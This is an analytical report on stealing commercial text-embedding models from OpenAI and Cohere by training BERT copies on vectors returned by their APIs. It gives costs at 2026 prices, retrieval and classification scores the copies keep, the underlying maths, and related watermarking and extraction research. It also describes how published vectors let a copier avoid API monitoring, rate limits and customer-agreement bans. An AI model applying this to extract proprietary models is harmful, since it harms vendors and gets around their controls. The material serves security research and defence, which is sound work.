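
### What the bill leaves out

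The published total covers one successful run with settings already chosen. Tamber and colleagues write that they made sensible choices and didn't search extensively for the best settings, so they probably spent little on tuning. Someone without their paper would need trial runs, but could do them on small samples. Twenty runs of 100,000 pairs cost about $89 in GPU time and need no new queries, because the vectors can be reused. A failed run at full size costs more, close to $198 if a BERT large run goes wrong on the last day.

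Evaluating a copy can cost more than making it. To measure how much search quality a copy has lost, a researcher needs the target's score on the same test, which requires the target's vectors for every document in the collection. BioASQ, one of the BEIR tests that Tamber and colleagues used, has about 15 million biomedical articles. OpenAI would charge over $140 to encode them even at 74 tokens each, and most abstracts are considerably longer. An attacker can skip nearly all of this and try the copy on a few hundred queries from their own work.

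Labor is probably the largest cost. Someone has to prepare the texts, handle interrupted downloads, write the training program and check the results, and a week of an engineer's time costs several times as much as the published bill.

The attacker can also download two expensive resources for free: BERT, which Google trained, and the MS MARCO queries and passages, which Microsoft collected. Without a public language model, the copy would have to learn English from the returned vectors alone, and a few hundred dollars would produce a much worse copy.

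### Vectors that Cohere gives away

The $68 for Cohere's vectors is avoidable. Tamber and colleagues point out that Cohere has published embed-english-v3.0 vectors for the MS MARCO passages, most of the training queries, and many BEIR collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. With these vectors, the only cost of copying Cohere's model is GPU time, which is $77 with BERT base or $198 with BERT large. The smallest run costs less than $5.

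Downloading the vectors also avoids the API, so Cohere has no account to monitor and there is no limit on calls to get around. Cohere's ban on training similar models may not apply either, because it is in a customer agreement that someone who only downloads a public dataset may never have accepted. Any license on the dataset would still apply.

Researchers can use the published BEIR vectors to measure Cohere's model without paying to encode the collections. An attacker could also train on them, which would add medical, financial and scientific text to the web passages. Those collections would then no longer be useful for testing the copy on unfamiliar material.

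Tamber and colleagues think many researchers appreciate the published vectors, but also that the vectors are one of the things that make Cohere's model easier to steal. Taking the files down now would have limited effect, because anyone who has already downloaded them can keep using them.

### The same sum at late-2026 prices

In November 2026, OpenAI still charged $0.13 per million tokens for text-embedding-3-large. Its cheaper model, text-embedding-3-small, was listed at $0.02 per million tokens in OpenAI's *Pricing* that September. At that price, a customer worried about losing the small model could embed the same 680 million tokens and collect the full set of pairs for about $14.

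OpenAI also sells a batch service, in which the customer submits a large file of requests and waits for the results. This suits copying, because training can't start until most of the vectors have arrived anyway. The batch price is $0.065 per million tokens, half the normal price, which reduces the cost of the vectors from $88 to $44. OpenAI's own pages once disagreed about the batch price, but a staff member gave this as the correct figure in *Inconsistent pricing for text-embedding-3-large between model card and pricing page*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, showed the same price in its *OpenAI* listing in August 2026.

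The Cohere model that Tamber and colleagues copied, embed-english-v3.0, also remained in use. When Cohere retired its previous generation of embedding models in April 2026, it recommended this model as one of the replacements. Cohere still bills embeddings by the token, apart from limited free use for trials. Future AGI's *Cohere Embed English v3* page, which tracks prices on Amazon's model-rental service, listed the model at $0.10 per million tokens in October 2026, the same price Tamber and colleagues used. AWS Marketplace's *Cohere Embed Model 3* page lists the multilingual version at $0.10 as well.

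A newer Cohere model, Embed 4, costs $0.12 per million tokens, according to CloudPrice's *Embed 4 Txt* page. The table applies all these prices to the same 680 million tokens, with GPU rent kept at the 2025 rate of $0.74 an hour.

| Target model | Vectors | Total with BERT base | Total with BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | $88 | $165 | $286 |
| The same, at the batch price | $44 | $121 | $242 |
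| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | $14 | $91 | $212 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | $68 | $145 | $266 |
| The same, with the published vectors | $0 | $77 | $198 |
| Cohere Embed 4 | $82 | $159 | $280 |

Tamber and colleagues copied only text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0. For the other models, the table shows the estimated cost of the same amount of data and training, but copies of those models might be better or worse.

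GPU rent now matters more than the price of vectors. Every 10 cents on the hourly rate adds about $10 to the cost of a BERT base copy and $27 to that of a BERT large copy. At OpenAI's normal price, the BERT large copy costs less than $300 only if the GPU rents for 79 cents an hour or less. At $1.30 an hour, the rate Tamber and colleagues used in 2024, it would cost $436. But a more expensive GPU is usually faster, so a higher hourly rate doesn't necessarily raise the total.

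Cohere's newest embedding models, Embed 5 Pro and Embed 5 Fast, also change the case for copying because they are designed to produce compatible vectors. Cohere recommends encoding documents with Pro and queries with Fast. Customers who have encoded their documents with Pro can therefore use a query encoder built for speed, which weakens one reason to make a copy. Compatibility could also help copiers, since a good copy of Fast should be able to search documents encoded with Pro.

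### Compared with paying the vendor or building a model

For a customer who only wants to save money, the copy has to replace enough paid use to cover its cost. At $0.13 per million tokens, the $165 copy of OpenAI's model pays for itself after about 1.3 billion tokens, or 17 million passages of MS MARCO length. At the batch price, the copy costs $121 and breaks even after about 1.9 billion tokens. Running the copy adds little to the cost. A full training pass over 8.7 million texts takes about two GPU hours, and encoding the same texts takes less because it doesn't require computing weight updates. Encoding them therefore costs at most $1.60, compared with $83 from OpenAI. A company that encodes a few million short texts a year would take years to recover the cost of the copy, even without counting labor.

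Tamber and colleagues write that commercial embedding models take substantial investment to develop, but they don't give a figure, so their study can't show what fraction of the original cost a copier avoids. A copier skips nearly all of the vendor's work of assembling training examples, running and discarding many experiments, and paying a research staff.

The vendor's past spending is also the wrong measure of what a competitor saves by copying, because the competitor could instead build an equally good encoder from public parts, as Arctic-Embed's developers did. Copying saves the difference between the cost of building that encoder and a few hundred dollars, which could be much less than OpenAI or Cohere originally spent.

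## How much search quality the copies keep

On web passages, a copy can search about as well as the service it imitates, but on other material it does clearly worse. Tamber and colleagues tested the copies trained on all 8.7 million pairs on the two MS MARCO tests and on 17 tests from BEIR. These are the average nDCG@10 scores when the copy encodes both queries and documents, with the share of the service's own score in parentheses:

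| | Service | BERT base copy | BERT large copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, MS MARCO tests | 71.1 | 71.4 (100%) | 71.8 (101%) |
| OpenAI, MS MARCO tests | 71.7 | 68.6 (96%) | 68.8 (96%) |
| Cohere, BEIR tests | 52.8 | 45.9 (87%) | 47.1 (89%) |
| OpenAI, BEIR tests | 52.5 | 43.5 (83%) | 46.7 (89%) |

The larger copy is barely better than the smaller one on MS MARCO. On BEIR, it scores 1.2 points higher for Cohere and 3.2 points higher for OpenAI. The two BERT large copies therefore have almost the same BEIR score, even though Cohere's model is much easier to copy from a small sample.

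The copies lose less quality when they only have to produce a long list of candidates. In the 2024 version of the study, which used copies the size of BERT base, the Cohere copy kept 86 percent of the service's nDCG@10 on BEIR but 94 percent of its Recall@100. The OpenAI copy kept 82 and 90 percent. A company that already passes the first hundred results to a slower, more accurate model would notice less of the loss.

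### Losses on individual tests

The 89 percent average combines some tests on which the copies are nearly as good as the service with others on which they are much worse. The BERT large copy of Cohere's model has one of its largest drops on FEVER, where the queries are factual claims and the documents are Wikipedia articles. It scores 70.7 there, compared with 89.0 for Cohere. On NQ, which pairs real questions with Wikipedia passages, it scores 50.7, compared with 61.6. The copy of OpenAI's model does badly on HotpotQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia articles (54.6, compared with 69.7 for OpenAI), and on the financial questions of FiQA (40.0, compared with 54.7). It keeps only 73 percent of OpenAI's score on FiQA, so the average overstates how well it handles financial questions.

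On other tests, the copies scored almost as well as the services. In the 2024 version, the OpenAI copy scored 87.6 on finding duplicate Quora questions, compared with 88.9 for OpenAI's service. The Cohere copy scored 69.2 on scientific claims, compared with 71.8 for Cohere's service.

The loss on FEVER is less serious than it looks for some uses. Most FEVER claims have a single relevant article, and if that article slips from first place to second, the query's score drops from 100 to 63. That slip on half of the claims would produce the 18-point loss. In the 2024 version, the Cohere copy had a Recall@100 of 94.0 on FEVER, against 96.5 for the service, but its nDCG@10 was 21 points lower. So the copy usually finds the right article but ranks others above it. A second model that reorders the results could repair much of this loss, but a chatbot that reads only the top result would often get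 the wrong page.

Chance can't explain these losses, because FEVER has 6,666 queries and HotpotQA has 7,405. Chance is more likely to affect the results on the coronavirus test, TREC-COVID, which has 50 queries, and the argument test, Touché, which has 49.

### Encoding the queries, the documents or both

A copy that encodes both documents and queries makes the vendor unnecessary, while one that encodes only queries still relies on document vectors the vendor has already supplied. The copy can also encode the documents while the vendor encodes each query, though every search then still depends on the vendor. This saves most of the bill when documents outnumber queries, because at OpenAI's price a million passages of 74 tokens cost $9.62 and a million queries of 10 tokens cost $1.30.

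When the copy of Cohere's model encodes only the queries, it scores 51.9 on BEIR, 98 percent of the service's 52.8. The OpenAI copy does best when it encodes only the documents, scoring 49.7 against the service's 52.5. It scores 47.4 when it encodes only the queries and 46.7 when it encodes both.

The 2024 version shows where the losses arise on individual tests. Its copies are smaller, and it doesn't include documents-only use.

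| Test | Cohere service | Queries only | Both | OpenAI service | Queries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.0 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 71.2 | 61.6 |
| NQ | 61.6 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 45.0 |
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| FiQA | 42.1 | 41.6 | 34.9 | 54.7 | 47.8 | 36.2 |
| TREC-COVID | 81.8 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 76.9 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
| ArguAna | 54.0 | 43.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 37.6 |
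| All 17 BEIR tests | 52.8 | 51.6 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 43.3 |

For Cohere, nearly all of the loss on FEVER and NQ comes from using the copy to encode the documents. The FEVER score falls by 2.2 points when the copy encodes only the queries, and by another 19.1 when it encodes the documents too. OpenAI's HotpotQA score instead falls by 20 points when the copy encodes only the queries, then recovers slightly when it also encodes the documents.

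The recovery is larger on TREC-COVID, from 49.6 to 61.1. The copy's errors seem to partly cancel when it encodes both queries and documents, as with the toy encoder's shifted positions. Missing vocabulary isn't enough to explain the low query-only score. BERT and MS MARCO are both older than the word COVID-19, which dates from 2020, but the Cohere copy had the same handicap and scored 80.9 in query-only use.

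A customer in query-only use could probably improve the copy with relevance judgments. Gupta, Mohan and colleagues (2026) did this for Microsoft's search advertising in *HARNESS-LM*. They first trained a small query encoder to match the vectors of a larger in-house encoder, which still encoded the ads. A separate relevance model classified 61.9 percent of the first hundred ads as relevant, compared with 62.4 percent when the larger encoder encoded both queries and ads. They then trained the small encoder on queries paired with relevant ads, keeping the ad vectors fixed, and reached 64.2 percent.

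If the document vectors stay fixed, the query encoder can improve at search and still work with the existing index. Someone copying OpenAI's model has already bought vectors for the MS MARCO passages, and the relevance judgments are free, so training further on those judgments would need no new queries. Tamber and colleagues didn't try this, though, and Microsoft had 250 million labeled pairs, far more than MS MARCO offers.

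### Why one exact side limits the damage

Let t be the target's vector for a query, s the copy's vector for the same query, and d the target's vector for a document, all of length 1. In query-only use, the document's score changes from t · d to s · d. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|s · d − t · d| = |(s − t) · d| ≤ ‖s − t‖ ‖d‖ = ‖s − t‖

No document's score can change by more than the distance between the true and the copied query vector. The same argument works with the roles of query and document exchanged. If the copy also replaces d with its own vector d′, the limit becomes the sum of two distances:

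|s · d′ − t · d| ≤ ‖s − t‖ + ‖d′ − d‖

Suppose a copy of the toy encoder gives the tire question the vector (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) instead of (0.8, 0.6, 0). The two vectors are 0.38 apart. The repair text's score falls from 0.96 to 0.86, and the soup recipe's rises from 0.36 to 0.58. Both changes are well within the limit, and the repair text still ranks first.

In practice, the changes are usually much smaller than the limit. If c is the cosine between s and t, then s can be split into a part along t and a part along some unit vector u at right angles to it:

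s · d = c (t · d) + √(1 − c²) (u · d)

The first term multiplies every document's score by the same number, so only the second can change the ranking. In 768 dimensions, a randomly chosen u has a dot product of roughly 1/√768, or 0.036, with any given document's vector. If a copied vector is 0.3 away from the true one, their cosine is 0.955 and the second term is about 0.01. Real errors aren't random, so the second term will sometimes be larger, but this estimate helps explain how a copy with visibly wrong vectors can rank documents well.

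In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) trained copies of a public encoder. Their best copy's vectors were an average distance of about 0.3 from the original's, yet it kept 96 percent of the original's search score when it encoded both queries and documents. Across versions of the copy saved during training, the score rose roughly in a straight line as the distance shrank. Extending that line suggests that a copy would match the original's score before the distance reached zero. They call this remaining distance a robustness margin, though none of their copies has been accurate enough to confirm it.

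The limit on how much a single score can change is the same whether the copy embeds the queries or the documents, but errors in a query harm the ranking less than errors of the same size in documents. If the copy gives a query the vector s instead of t, the gap between the scores of documents d₁ and d₂ changes by (s − t) · (d₁ − d₂), which is at most ‖s − t‖ ‖d₁ − d₂‖. Documents on the same subject have vectors close together, so their scores change by nearly the same amount. When the copy embeds the documents, each one has its own error, and in a collection of millions some irrelevant documents will happen to move toward the query and outrank the right one.

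That fits Cohere's results on FEVER (5.4 million documents) and NQ (2.7 million). HotpotQA is an exception. It has 5.2 million documents, but encoding them with the copy lowered the score by only another 2.6 points.

The OpenAI copy loses an average of 5.1 points with copied queries and 2.8 with copied documents, contrary to the simple expectation that copying the queries is safer. Its query vectors are therefore probably much less accurate than its document vectors, perhaps because about 92 percent of the training texts were passages. Short queries may also be harder for a small model because they leave more of the meaning to be inferred. With both sides copied, the loss is 5.8 points, less than the 7.9-point sum of the separate losses, which again suggests that some errors cancel.

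If the shortage of queries is the cause, it is cheap to fix, since OpenAI would charge about $10 to embed eight million more queries of 10 tokens each. In short trial runs with a public target, Vujanic and Rückstieß found that training on queries helped more than training on documents, but that using both worked best.

### The effect of training only on web passages

The copies do best on MS MARCO, the source of all their training texts. Tamber and colleagues didn't compare this training set with a more varied one of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the loss on BEIR comes from the choice of texts.

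Gupta and colleagues made nearly that comparison with their query encoder. Trained only on search queries from the advertising system, it scored 23.0 in nDCG@10 on a broad multilingual benchmark, against 42.1 for the larger encoder. When half of the training texts came from a public collection in over 200 languages, it scored 39.8, and its precision on ads hardly changed, from 61.9 to 61.8. So most of the loss on general material came from the narrow training texts. This effect would probably be smaller for MS MARCO, which covers many subjects, and for tests in English only.

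In query-only use, the Cohere copy lost 11 points on ArguAna, while the OpenAI copy lost nothing. Query length may explain the difference. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, often a paragraph long, while the MS MARCO queries are short questions, so the Cohere copy had hardly ever received a paragraph with "Query: " in front. OpenAI's model gives a text the same vector whether it is a query or a document, so that copy could apply what it had learned from passages. A copier of Cohere's model could test this explanation by buying query vectors for some of the passages.

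### Copying both services at once

Tamber and colleagues trained one copy on Cohere and OpenAI vectors joined together. It averaged 57.7 across six tests, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI's. The combined copy still scored below both services, which averaged 59.1 (Cohere) and 60.2 (OpenAI). Two of the tests used MS MARCO passages, and the other four came from BEIR and covered coronavirus papers, nutrition, citations and scientific claims.

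Combining the two services helps because they make different mistakes. In the 2024 version, searching directly with the joined vectors averaged 62.6 on these six tests, 2.4 points above the better service. The copy of the joined vectors beat the better single-service copy by 1.0 point. But on ArguAna, which the 2024 comparison also included, the joined vectors scored 42.0, while Cohere's vectors alone scored 54.0.

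Buying the second set of vectors would raise the total cost with BERT large to about $354, including GPU rental, or $286 with the vectors that Cohere gives away. This is hard to justify for a one-point gain if the aim is only better search. Developers of open encoders also train on more than one set of vectors, using public targets. *Jasper and Stella* (2024) describes an encoder trained in four stages on the vectors of several larger ones, with a cosine loss and two other losses that compare pairs of texts.

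### What BERT can do without the vendor's vectors

A copy's score can't show how much the purchased vectors contributed, because BERT can learn to search without them. Tamber and colleagues give no score for a BERT model that trained on the same texts without the vendor's vectors, although the comparison was available. Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, had already tested several BERT-based models on BEIR, and Jimmy Lin, who took part in the copying study as well, worked on theirs too. In 2024, Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, tested more recent ones. Averaging their scores over the same 17 tests gives:

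| Search method | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 43.1 |
| BERT base copy of OpenAI's model | 43.5 |
| Contriever trained on MS MARCO judgments | 45.4 |
| BERT base copy of Cohere's model | 45.9 |
| BERT large copy of OpenAI's model | 46.7 |
| BERT large copy of Cohere's model | 47.1 |
| SPLADE++ | 48.5 |
| BGE base | 51.4 |
| OpenAI's service | 52.5 |
| Cohere's service | 52.8 |

The smaller copy of OpenAI's model barely beats BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching formula with no neural network. Two tests on which BM25 is unusually strong, Touché and the biomedical test BioASQ, raise its average, but this is still a weak result for a method meant to reproduce a leading commercial encoder. SPLADE++ uses a language model to choose and weight keywords, and BGE base is an ordinary public encoder the size of BERT base.

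Contriever, a BERT base model first trained for search on unlabeled text, is the closest thing to the missing baseline. Kamalloo and colleagues tested a version trained further on MS MARCO's free relevance judgments, and it averaged 45.4. In the 2024 version of the copying study, the full-data copies started from the same unlabeled stage of Contriever and also used MS MARCO, but learned from the vendors' vectors. They averaged 45.3 for Cohere and 43.3 for OpenAI. The purchased vectors brought no improvement in average search quality over the free judgments when the passages and starting weights were the same.

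The averages hide differences between datasets. The Cohere copy scored 10 points higher than Contriever on TREC-COVID but 8 points lower on FEVER, where Contriever scored 75.8. Contriever's score shows that a model can learn to search Wikipedia fairly well from MS MARCO, so the narrow training texts can't be the only reason the copy did badly on FEVER.

Arctic-Embed is a stronger alternative. Tamber and colleagues cite an MTEB score of 55.1 for it, but this isn't comparable with their BEIR averages, because only 13 of MTEB's 15 search tests are among their 17. The model also started from a version of BERT base that other researchers had already trained for search. However, *Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports every test score for a trial model that started from plain BERT base. On the 13 shared tests, the trial model averages 55.7, compared with 55.4 for Cohere's service,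 54.9 for OpenAI's and about 49 for the BERT large copies.

Its developers trained it on data from HotpotQA, NQ and FEVER, which makes those three tests easier for it. On the other ten tests it averages 50.4, still level with Cohere's 49.9 and OpenAI's 50.1. The BERT base copies from 2024 average 43.2 on the same ten. So BERT base is large enough to match the services at search, and the copies' losses come from how they were trained or from the difficulty of imitating another model exactly.

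That quality took far more data. Merrick and colleagues collected 308 million pairs of queries and documents, after filtering about 2 billion documents, and then used another million carefully chosen examples. The difference in computing was smaller. Training a model of this size took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 198 GPU hours, while a BERT base copy took 104 hours on a slower GPU.

### Whether the copies replicate the services

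According to the abstract of the 2025 version, one can "replicate the retrieval effectiveness of commercial embedding models" for under $300. The scores support this for Cohere's model on web passages. On BEIR, the BERT large copies reach 89 percent of the services' scores, but BM25 already reaches 82 percent. The copies therefore close only about two-fifths of the gap between BM25 and the services.

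The claim is strongest for query-only use of Cohere's model, where the copy covers about nine-tenths of that distance. A public encoder can't replace the copy in this case, because its vectors wouldn't match Cohere's. The claim is weaker for OpenAI's model, because an owner who still has the original texts would get better average results by re-encoding everything with BGE base (51.4) than by using the copy for queries (47.4) or documents (49.7).

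Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the experiment on a commercial service since 2025. Raelijohn and colleagues cite it in 2026 as evidence that API access can be enough to copy an encoder, but they don't repeat it. The average BEIR scores for copies the size of BERT base changed little between the original researchers' two versions, from 45.3 to 45.9 for Cohere and from 43.3 to 43.5 for OpenAI. An outsider could check the Cohere result cheaply with the vectors Cohere has published.

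## How much similarity and classification quality the copies keep

Companies also use embeddings to sort support tickets by topic, filter spam and find sentences that mean the same thing. Tamber and colleagues tested only search, so their scores don't show how well a copy of OpenAI's or Cohere's model would do these other jobs. The evidence on these jobs is much thinner than the evidence on search, and comes from an experimental theft in 2023 and from copies that watermarking researchers trained for their tests.

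### The 2023 theft of sentence encoders

Krishna and colleagues (2019) copied BERT models trained to answer questions or compare sentences, and Tamber and colleagues note that the copies did only slightly worse than the originals. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (2023), Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues copied sentence encoders instead. Their targets were versions of TinyBERT (a compressed BERT), BERT base and RoBERTa large (a bigger relative of BERT), all public language models, each further trained on natural-language-inference data.

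This data consists of sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences are related. For example, "A man is repairing a bicycle" implies "A person is fixing something" and contradicts "The man is asleep". An encoder trained on such pairs usually learns to place a sentence near those it implies and away from those it contradicts. Dziedzic and colleagues scored their copies on SentEval, whose tasks include telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

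The 2023 paper's main result is that copying took up to 40 times fewer queries than the target had training examples. *Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* (2022) had given the figure as 40, without the "up to". This ratio doesn't show how good the copies were, and neither the 2023 abstract nor the summary by Tamber and colleagues gives the number of queries, the training loss, or the SentEval scores of the targets and copies.

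### What "40 times fewer queries" compares

If a target trained on a million examples, 40 times fewer would mean 25,000 queries. This is a ratio of examples, and it says little about money. Let N be the number of training examples, d the cost of each and T the cost of the target's computing. Let q be the number of queries, p the price of each and C the cost of the copy's computing. The target then costs this many times as much as the copy:

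(N d + T) / (q p + C)

This equals N/q only by coincidence, for example if a training example costs the same as a query and computing is free. In practice, d can be close to zero because anyone can download large natural-language-inference collections. At OpenAI's price of $0.13 per million tokens, querying 25,000 texts of 74 tokens each costs only 24 cents. Computing is therefore the main expense on both sides.

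The 2023 abstract reports that copying took much less computation than training the target, but gives no figure. The amount of computation can't be worked out from the number of queries, because a copier can use each pair many times. Tamber and colleagues allowed 150 passes in their smaller runs. At that rate, 25,000 pairs would provide 3.75 million comparisons, as many as the target would get from nearly four passes over its million examples.

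The two ratios can differ widely for image encoders. In *On stealing and defending self-supervised models*, Dziedzic and Papernot report stealing an encoder with less than a fifth as many queries as the target had training examples. They also cite other researchers' estimate that one image encoder cost at least $5,713.92 to train and about $72.49 to steal, a ratio of about 79. These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to convert one ratio into the other.

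The copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's models used 35 times fewer pairs than Arctic-Embed's developers collected, but a BERT base copy took more than half as many GPU hours as Arctic-Embed, although on a slower GPU.

A larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean a model is easier to copy. If a developer doubles the target's training data and a copier still needs 25,000 queries, the ratio rises from 40 to 80. The ratio also leaves out the large amount of text used to pretrain BERT and RoBERTa.

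### Which conclusions survive the criticism

Tamber and colleagues object that SentEval predates BERT. It is also a lenient test of a copy, because it trains a new classifier on the copy's vectors, and the classifier can adapt to many of their faults. BERT's vectors already contain a good deal of information about whether a review is positive, so a copy's score needs to be compared with its starting model's to show how much the target's vectors contributed.

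They also object that the target encoders were trained for natural-language inference rather than general use. Inference data mostly compares one short sentence with another, while search matches a question to a passage that answers it. "Repairing a punctured bicycle tube" is a good result for "How do I fix a flat tire?", though neither implies the other. An encoder with such narrow training is probably easier to imitate than one that has to handle medical articles, financial questions and web pages.

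Their last objection is that the attacker knew the target's architecture and training data, and so could start from the same or a similar model and use texts from the same datasets. Raelijohn and colleagues describe an attacker who knows less, who might learn the architecture family and possibly the pretraining data from the API, and who trains on sentence pairs from any public source. Both descriptions could be right if the study allowed any public text in principle but used the target's own datasets in its experiments. In that case, the 40-fold saving comes from unusually favorable conditions.

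The three objections don't overturn the basic finding that returned vectors are enough to train a useful copy. Tamber and colleagues themselves trained such copies of commercial models without knowing the models' architecture or training data. The 40-fold figure may well be correct for the encoders in the 2023 study, but nobody can apply it to OpenAI's or Cohere's model without knowing how many examples the vendor used. The "easy to steal" finding also didn't cover search, where the later copies lost about a tenth or more of the services' quality on unfamiliar material.

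### Copies of OpenAI's older model in watermarking studies

Researchers who design watermarks for embeddings need copied models to test the watermarks on, and several have copied a commercial model. In *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023), Peng, Yi and colleagues copied OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which returns 1,536 numbers per text, a year before Tamber and colleagues published their study.

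Peng and colleagues built their copies from BERT models with 29 million, 108 million and 333 million parameters. They added two layers to produce vectors of the right length and trained with squared error. They used four public collections of texts, containing film reviews (SST2), news headlines (MIND), news articles (AG News) and emails (Enron Spam). The smallest has 33,716 texts and the largest 130,383, so the copying was on a small scale, comparable to the cheapest runs by Tamber and colleagues. Copying worked best when no values in the added layers were randomly switched off, and it stopped working when the rate went above 40 percent.

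Peng and colleagues report classification accuracies of up to 95 percent for a classifier trained on the service's own vectors rather than the copies'. They ran this test to check that a watermark hadn't made the service's vectors less useful to customers. For the copies, they report only whether the watermark carried over.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) also measured accuracy on the provider's vectors in *From Essence to Defense*. They copied the same OpenAI model with BERT base, two added layers and three passes through the data. They took this measure of accuracy from Peng and colleagues and three later watermarking studies, so the practice is common. *RegionMarker*, by Yang and colleagues, reports an accuracy of about 93 percent for shifted vectors. This is close to the service's own accuracy in both studies, and may also have been measured on the provider's vectors.

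The table shows the accuracies for OpenAI's vectors without a watermark. The last two columns show Li and colleagues' test results for WET, an existing method that applies the same linear transformation to every vector.

| Task | OpenAI's vectors (Peng) | OpenAI's vectors (Li) | Transformed vectors (Li) | Cosine between original and transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 0.28 |
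| News topics, MIND | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 0.27 |
| News topics, AG News | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 0.29 |
| Spam detection | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 0.28 |

None of these numbers measures a copy's accuracy. The watermarking studies assume that good copies are possible and examine how to recognize them. Peng and colleagues support this assumption by citing *StolenEncoder* (2022), which Tamber and colleagues list among studies of image encoders. Li and colleagues add that some imitation models have outperformed their targets, but their examples are systems for sentiment analysis, translation and radiology reports, not text encoders.

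A researcher could easily measure the missing accuracy by training the same small classifier three times, on vectors from the service, the copy and plain BERT. The texts would have to be new to the copy, because these studies use the same four collections to train the copy and to test classification. Those collections also come with labels, so a thief who wanted only a spam filter could train BERT on the labels without paying OpenAI. This kind of testing is easier when the target model is public, and Vujanic and Rückstieß did it for leaf-mt, a copy meant for many tasks.

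### Why a copy can classify well and search badly

A classifier needs a few broad divisions between texts, while a search engine needs the right order among close neighbors. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, so that an angle is enough to describe each one. A copy reproduces the target's vectors with errors of between 2 and 12 degrees:

| Text | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| How do I fix a flat tire? (the query) | 10° | 12° |
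| Repairing a punctured bicycle tube | 16° | 24° |
| Replacing a worn bicycle chain | 26° | 14° |
| A recipe for lentil soup | 80° | 76° |
| How to bake rye bread | 95° | 99° |

The copy scores very well on the measure used in training, with an average cosine of 0.993 between its vectors and the target's. A classifier that separates bicycles from cooking at 50 degrees labels every text correctly with either encoder. But in a search, the target ranks the tube text first, at 6 degrees from the query, while the copy ranks the chain text first, at 2 degrees. If only the tube text is relevant, nDCG@10 drops from 100 with the target to 63 with the copy.

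A simple classifier multiplies a text's vector by weights w, which we can scale to length 1, and checks whether the result is above a threshold b. As with a document's score in query-only use, the copy can't change this result by more than its error, the distance between its vector and the target's vector t. The text therefore keeps its class if it is farther than that from the dividing line, a distance of |w · t − b|. The chain text is 0.41 from the line and its error is 0.21, so it keeps its class. In the search, the target's cosines for the tube and chain texts are 0.995 and 0.961, a gap of 0.034, and errors of this size can easily reverse their order. Adding millions of documents to a search engine makes such gaps smaller because more documents are close to each query, while classifying millions more texts doesn't move the dividing line.

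Training the classifier on the copy's vectors gives it a further advantage, which explains the transformed vectors in the table from Li and colleagues. Those vectors are about 74 degrees from the originals, but accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. If the transformation multiplies each vector x by an invertible grid of numbers A, a classifier can use the weights w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which give

w′ · (A x) = w · x

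Every text then gets the same result as before. A search engine that compares vectors by cosine can't make this correction, because it has no training step. If it compared transformed queries with untransformed documents, the results would probably be useless. The table shows that high classification accuracy is poor evidence of a close match. But a real copy is harder for the classifier to correct, because its errors vary from text to text and no single set of weights can undo them all, so the table doesn't show that a copy with a cosine of 0.28 to its target would classify well.

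Sentence-similarity tests are stricter than classification because they depend on the order of many pairs. The five texts in the example make ten pairs. If people's ratings rank these pairs exactly as the target does, the target's Spearman correlation is 1 and the copy's is 0.87. The copy puts some of the close pairs in the wrong order, but it still places texts on the same subject nearer together than texts on different subjects. Similarity tests usually include pairs that range from unrelated to equivalent in meaning, so getting these broad differences right raises a copy's score.

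For copies of commercial models, the closest available evidence is the search test for duplicate Quora questions, which also depends on recognizing that two short texts mean the same thing. The OpenAI copy from 2024 scored only 1.3 points below the original, but the Cohere copy scored 81.2, compared with 88.7 for the original. When the Cohere copy encoded only the queries and the stored questions kept their Cohere vectors, the score was 88.1. A company that has already encoded its questions with Cohere would therefore lose very little by using the copy to match new questions against them.

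## Results of the same training when the target is a public model

Vujanic and Rückstieß, researchers at the database company MongoDB, have applied this kind of training to encoders that anyone may download and copy. They call their method LEAF, and the computational linguistics conference ACL accepted their paper for 2026. They published two copies, leaf-ir for search and leaf-mt for many tasks, under a permissive license.

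This copying is permitted, but it needs only a set of texts and the target's vectors for them, which a customer of an embedding API would also have. Vujanic and Rückstieß could pick their targets, compute the vectors themselves and train on a wider mix of texts than Tamber and colleagues did, so their results suggest how well a copier might do under better conditions.

### How LEAF trains a copy

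Both copies use MiniLM-L6-v2, a public model with 23 million parameters, about a fifth as many as BERT base. As in the copies of commercial models, a linear layer expands the averaged token vector to the target's dimension. The only loss is the distance ‖s − t‖ between the copy's vector s and the target's vector t.

Training on the plain distance weights texts differently from the cosine loss, which is half the squared distance. The gradient of the squared distance is 2(s − t), so a text at a distance of 0.1 produces a gradient a third as large as one at 0.3. The gradient of the plain distance is (s − t)/‖s − t‖, which always has length 1, so both texts contribute equally and the copy keeps improving on texts it already handles fairly well.

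The training set has about 6.6 million texts. Of these, 4.7 million are documents, mostly web pages, news articles, and short definitions that a language model wrote for a long list of English words. The other 1.9 million are queries, including shoppers' questions, MS MARCO searches, biomedical questions, and trivia. Queries make up 28 percent of the texts, compared with roughly 8 percent when the targets were OpenAI's and Cohere's models.

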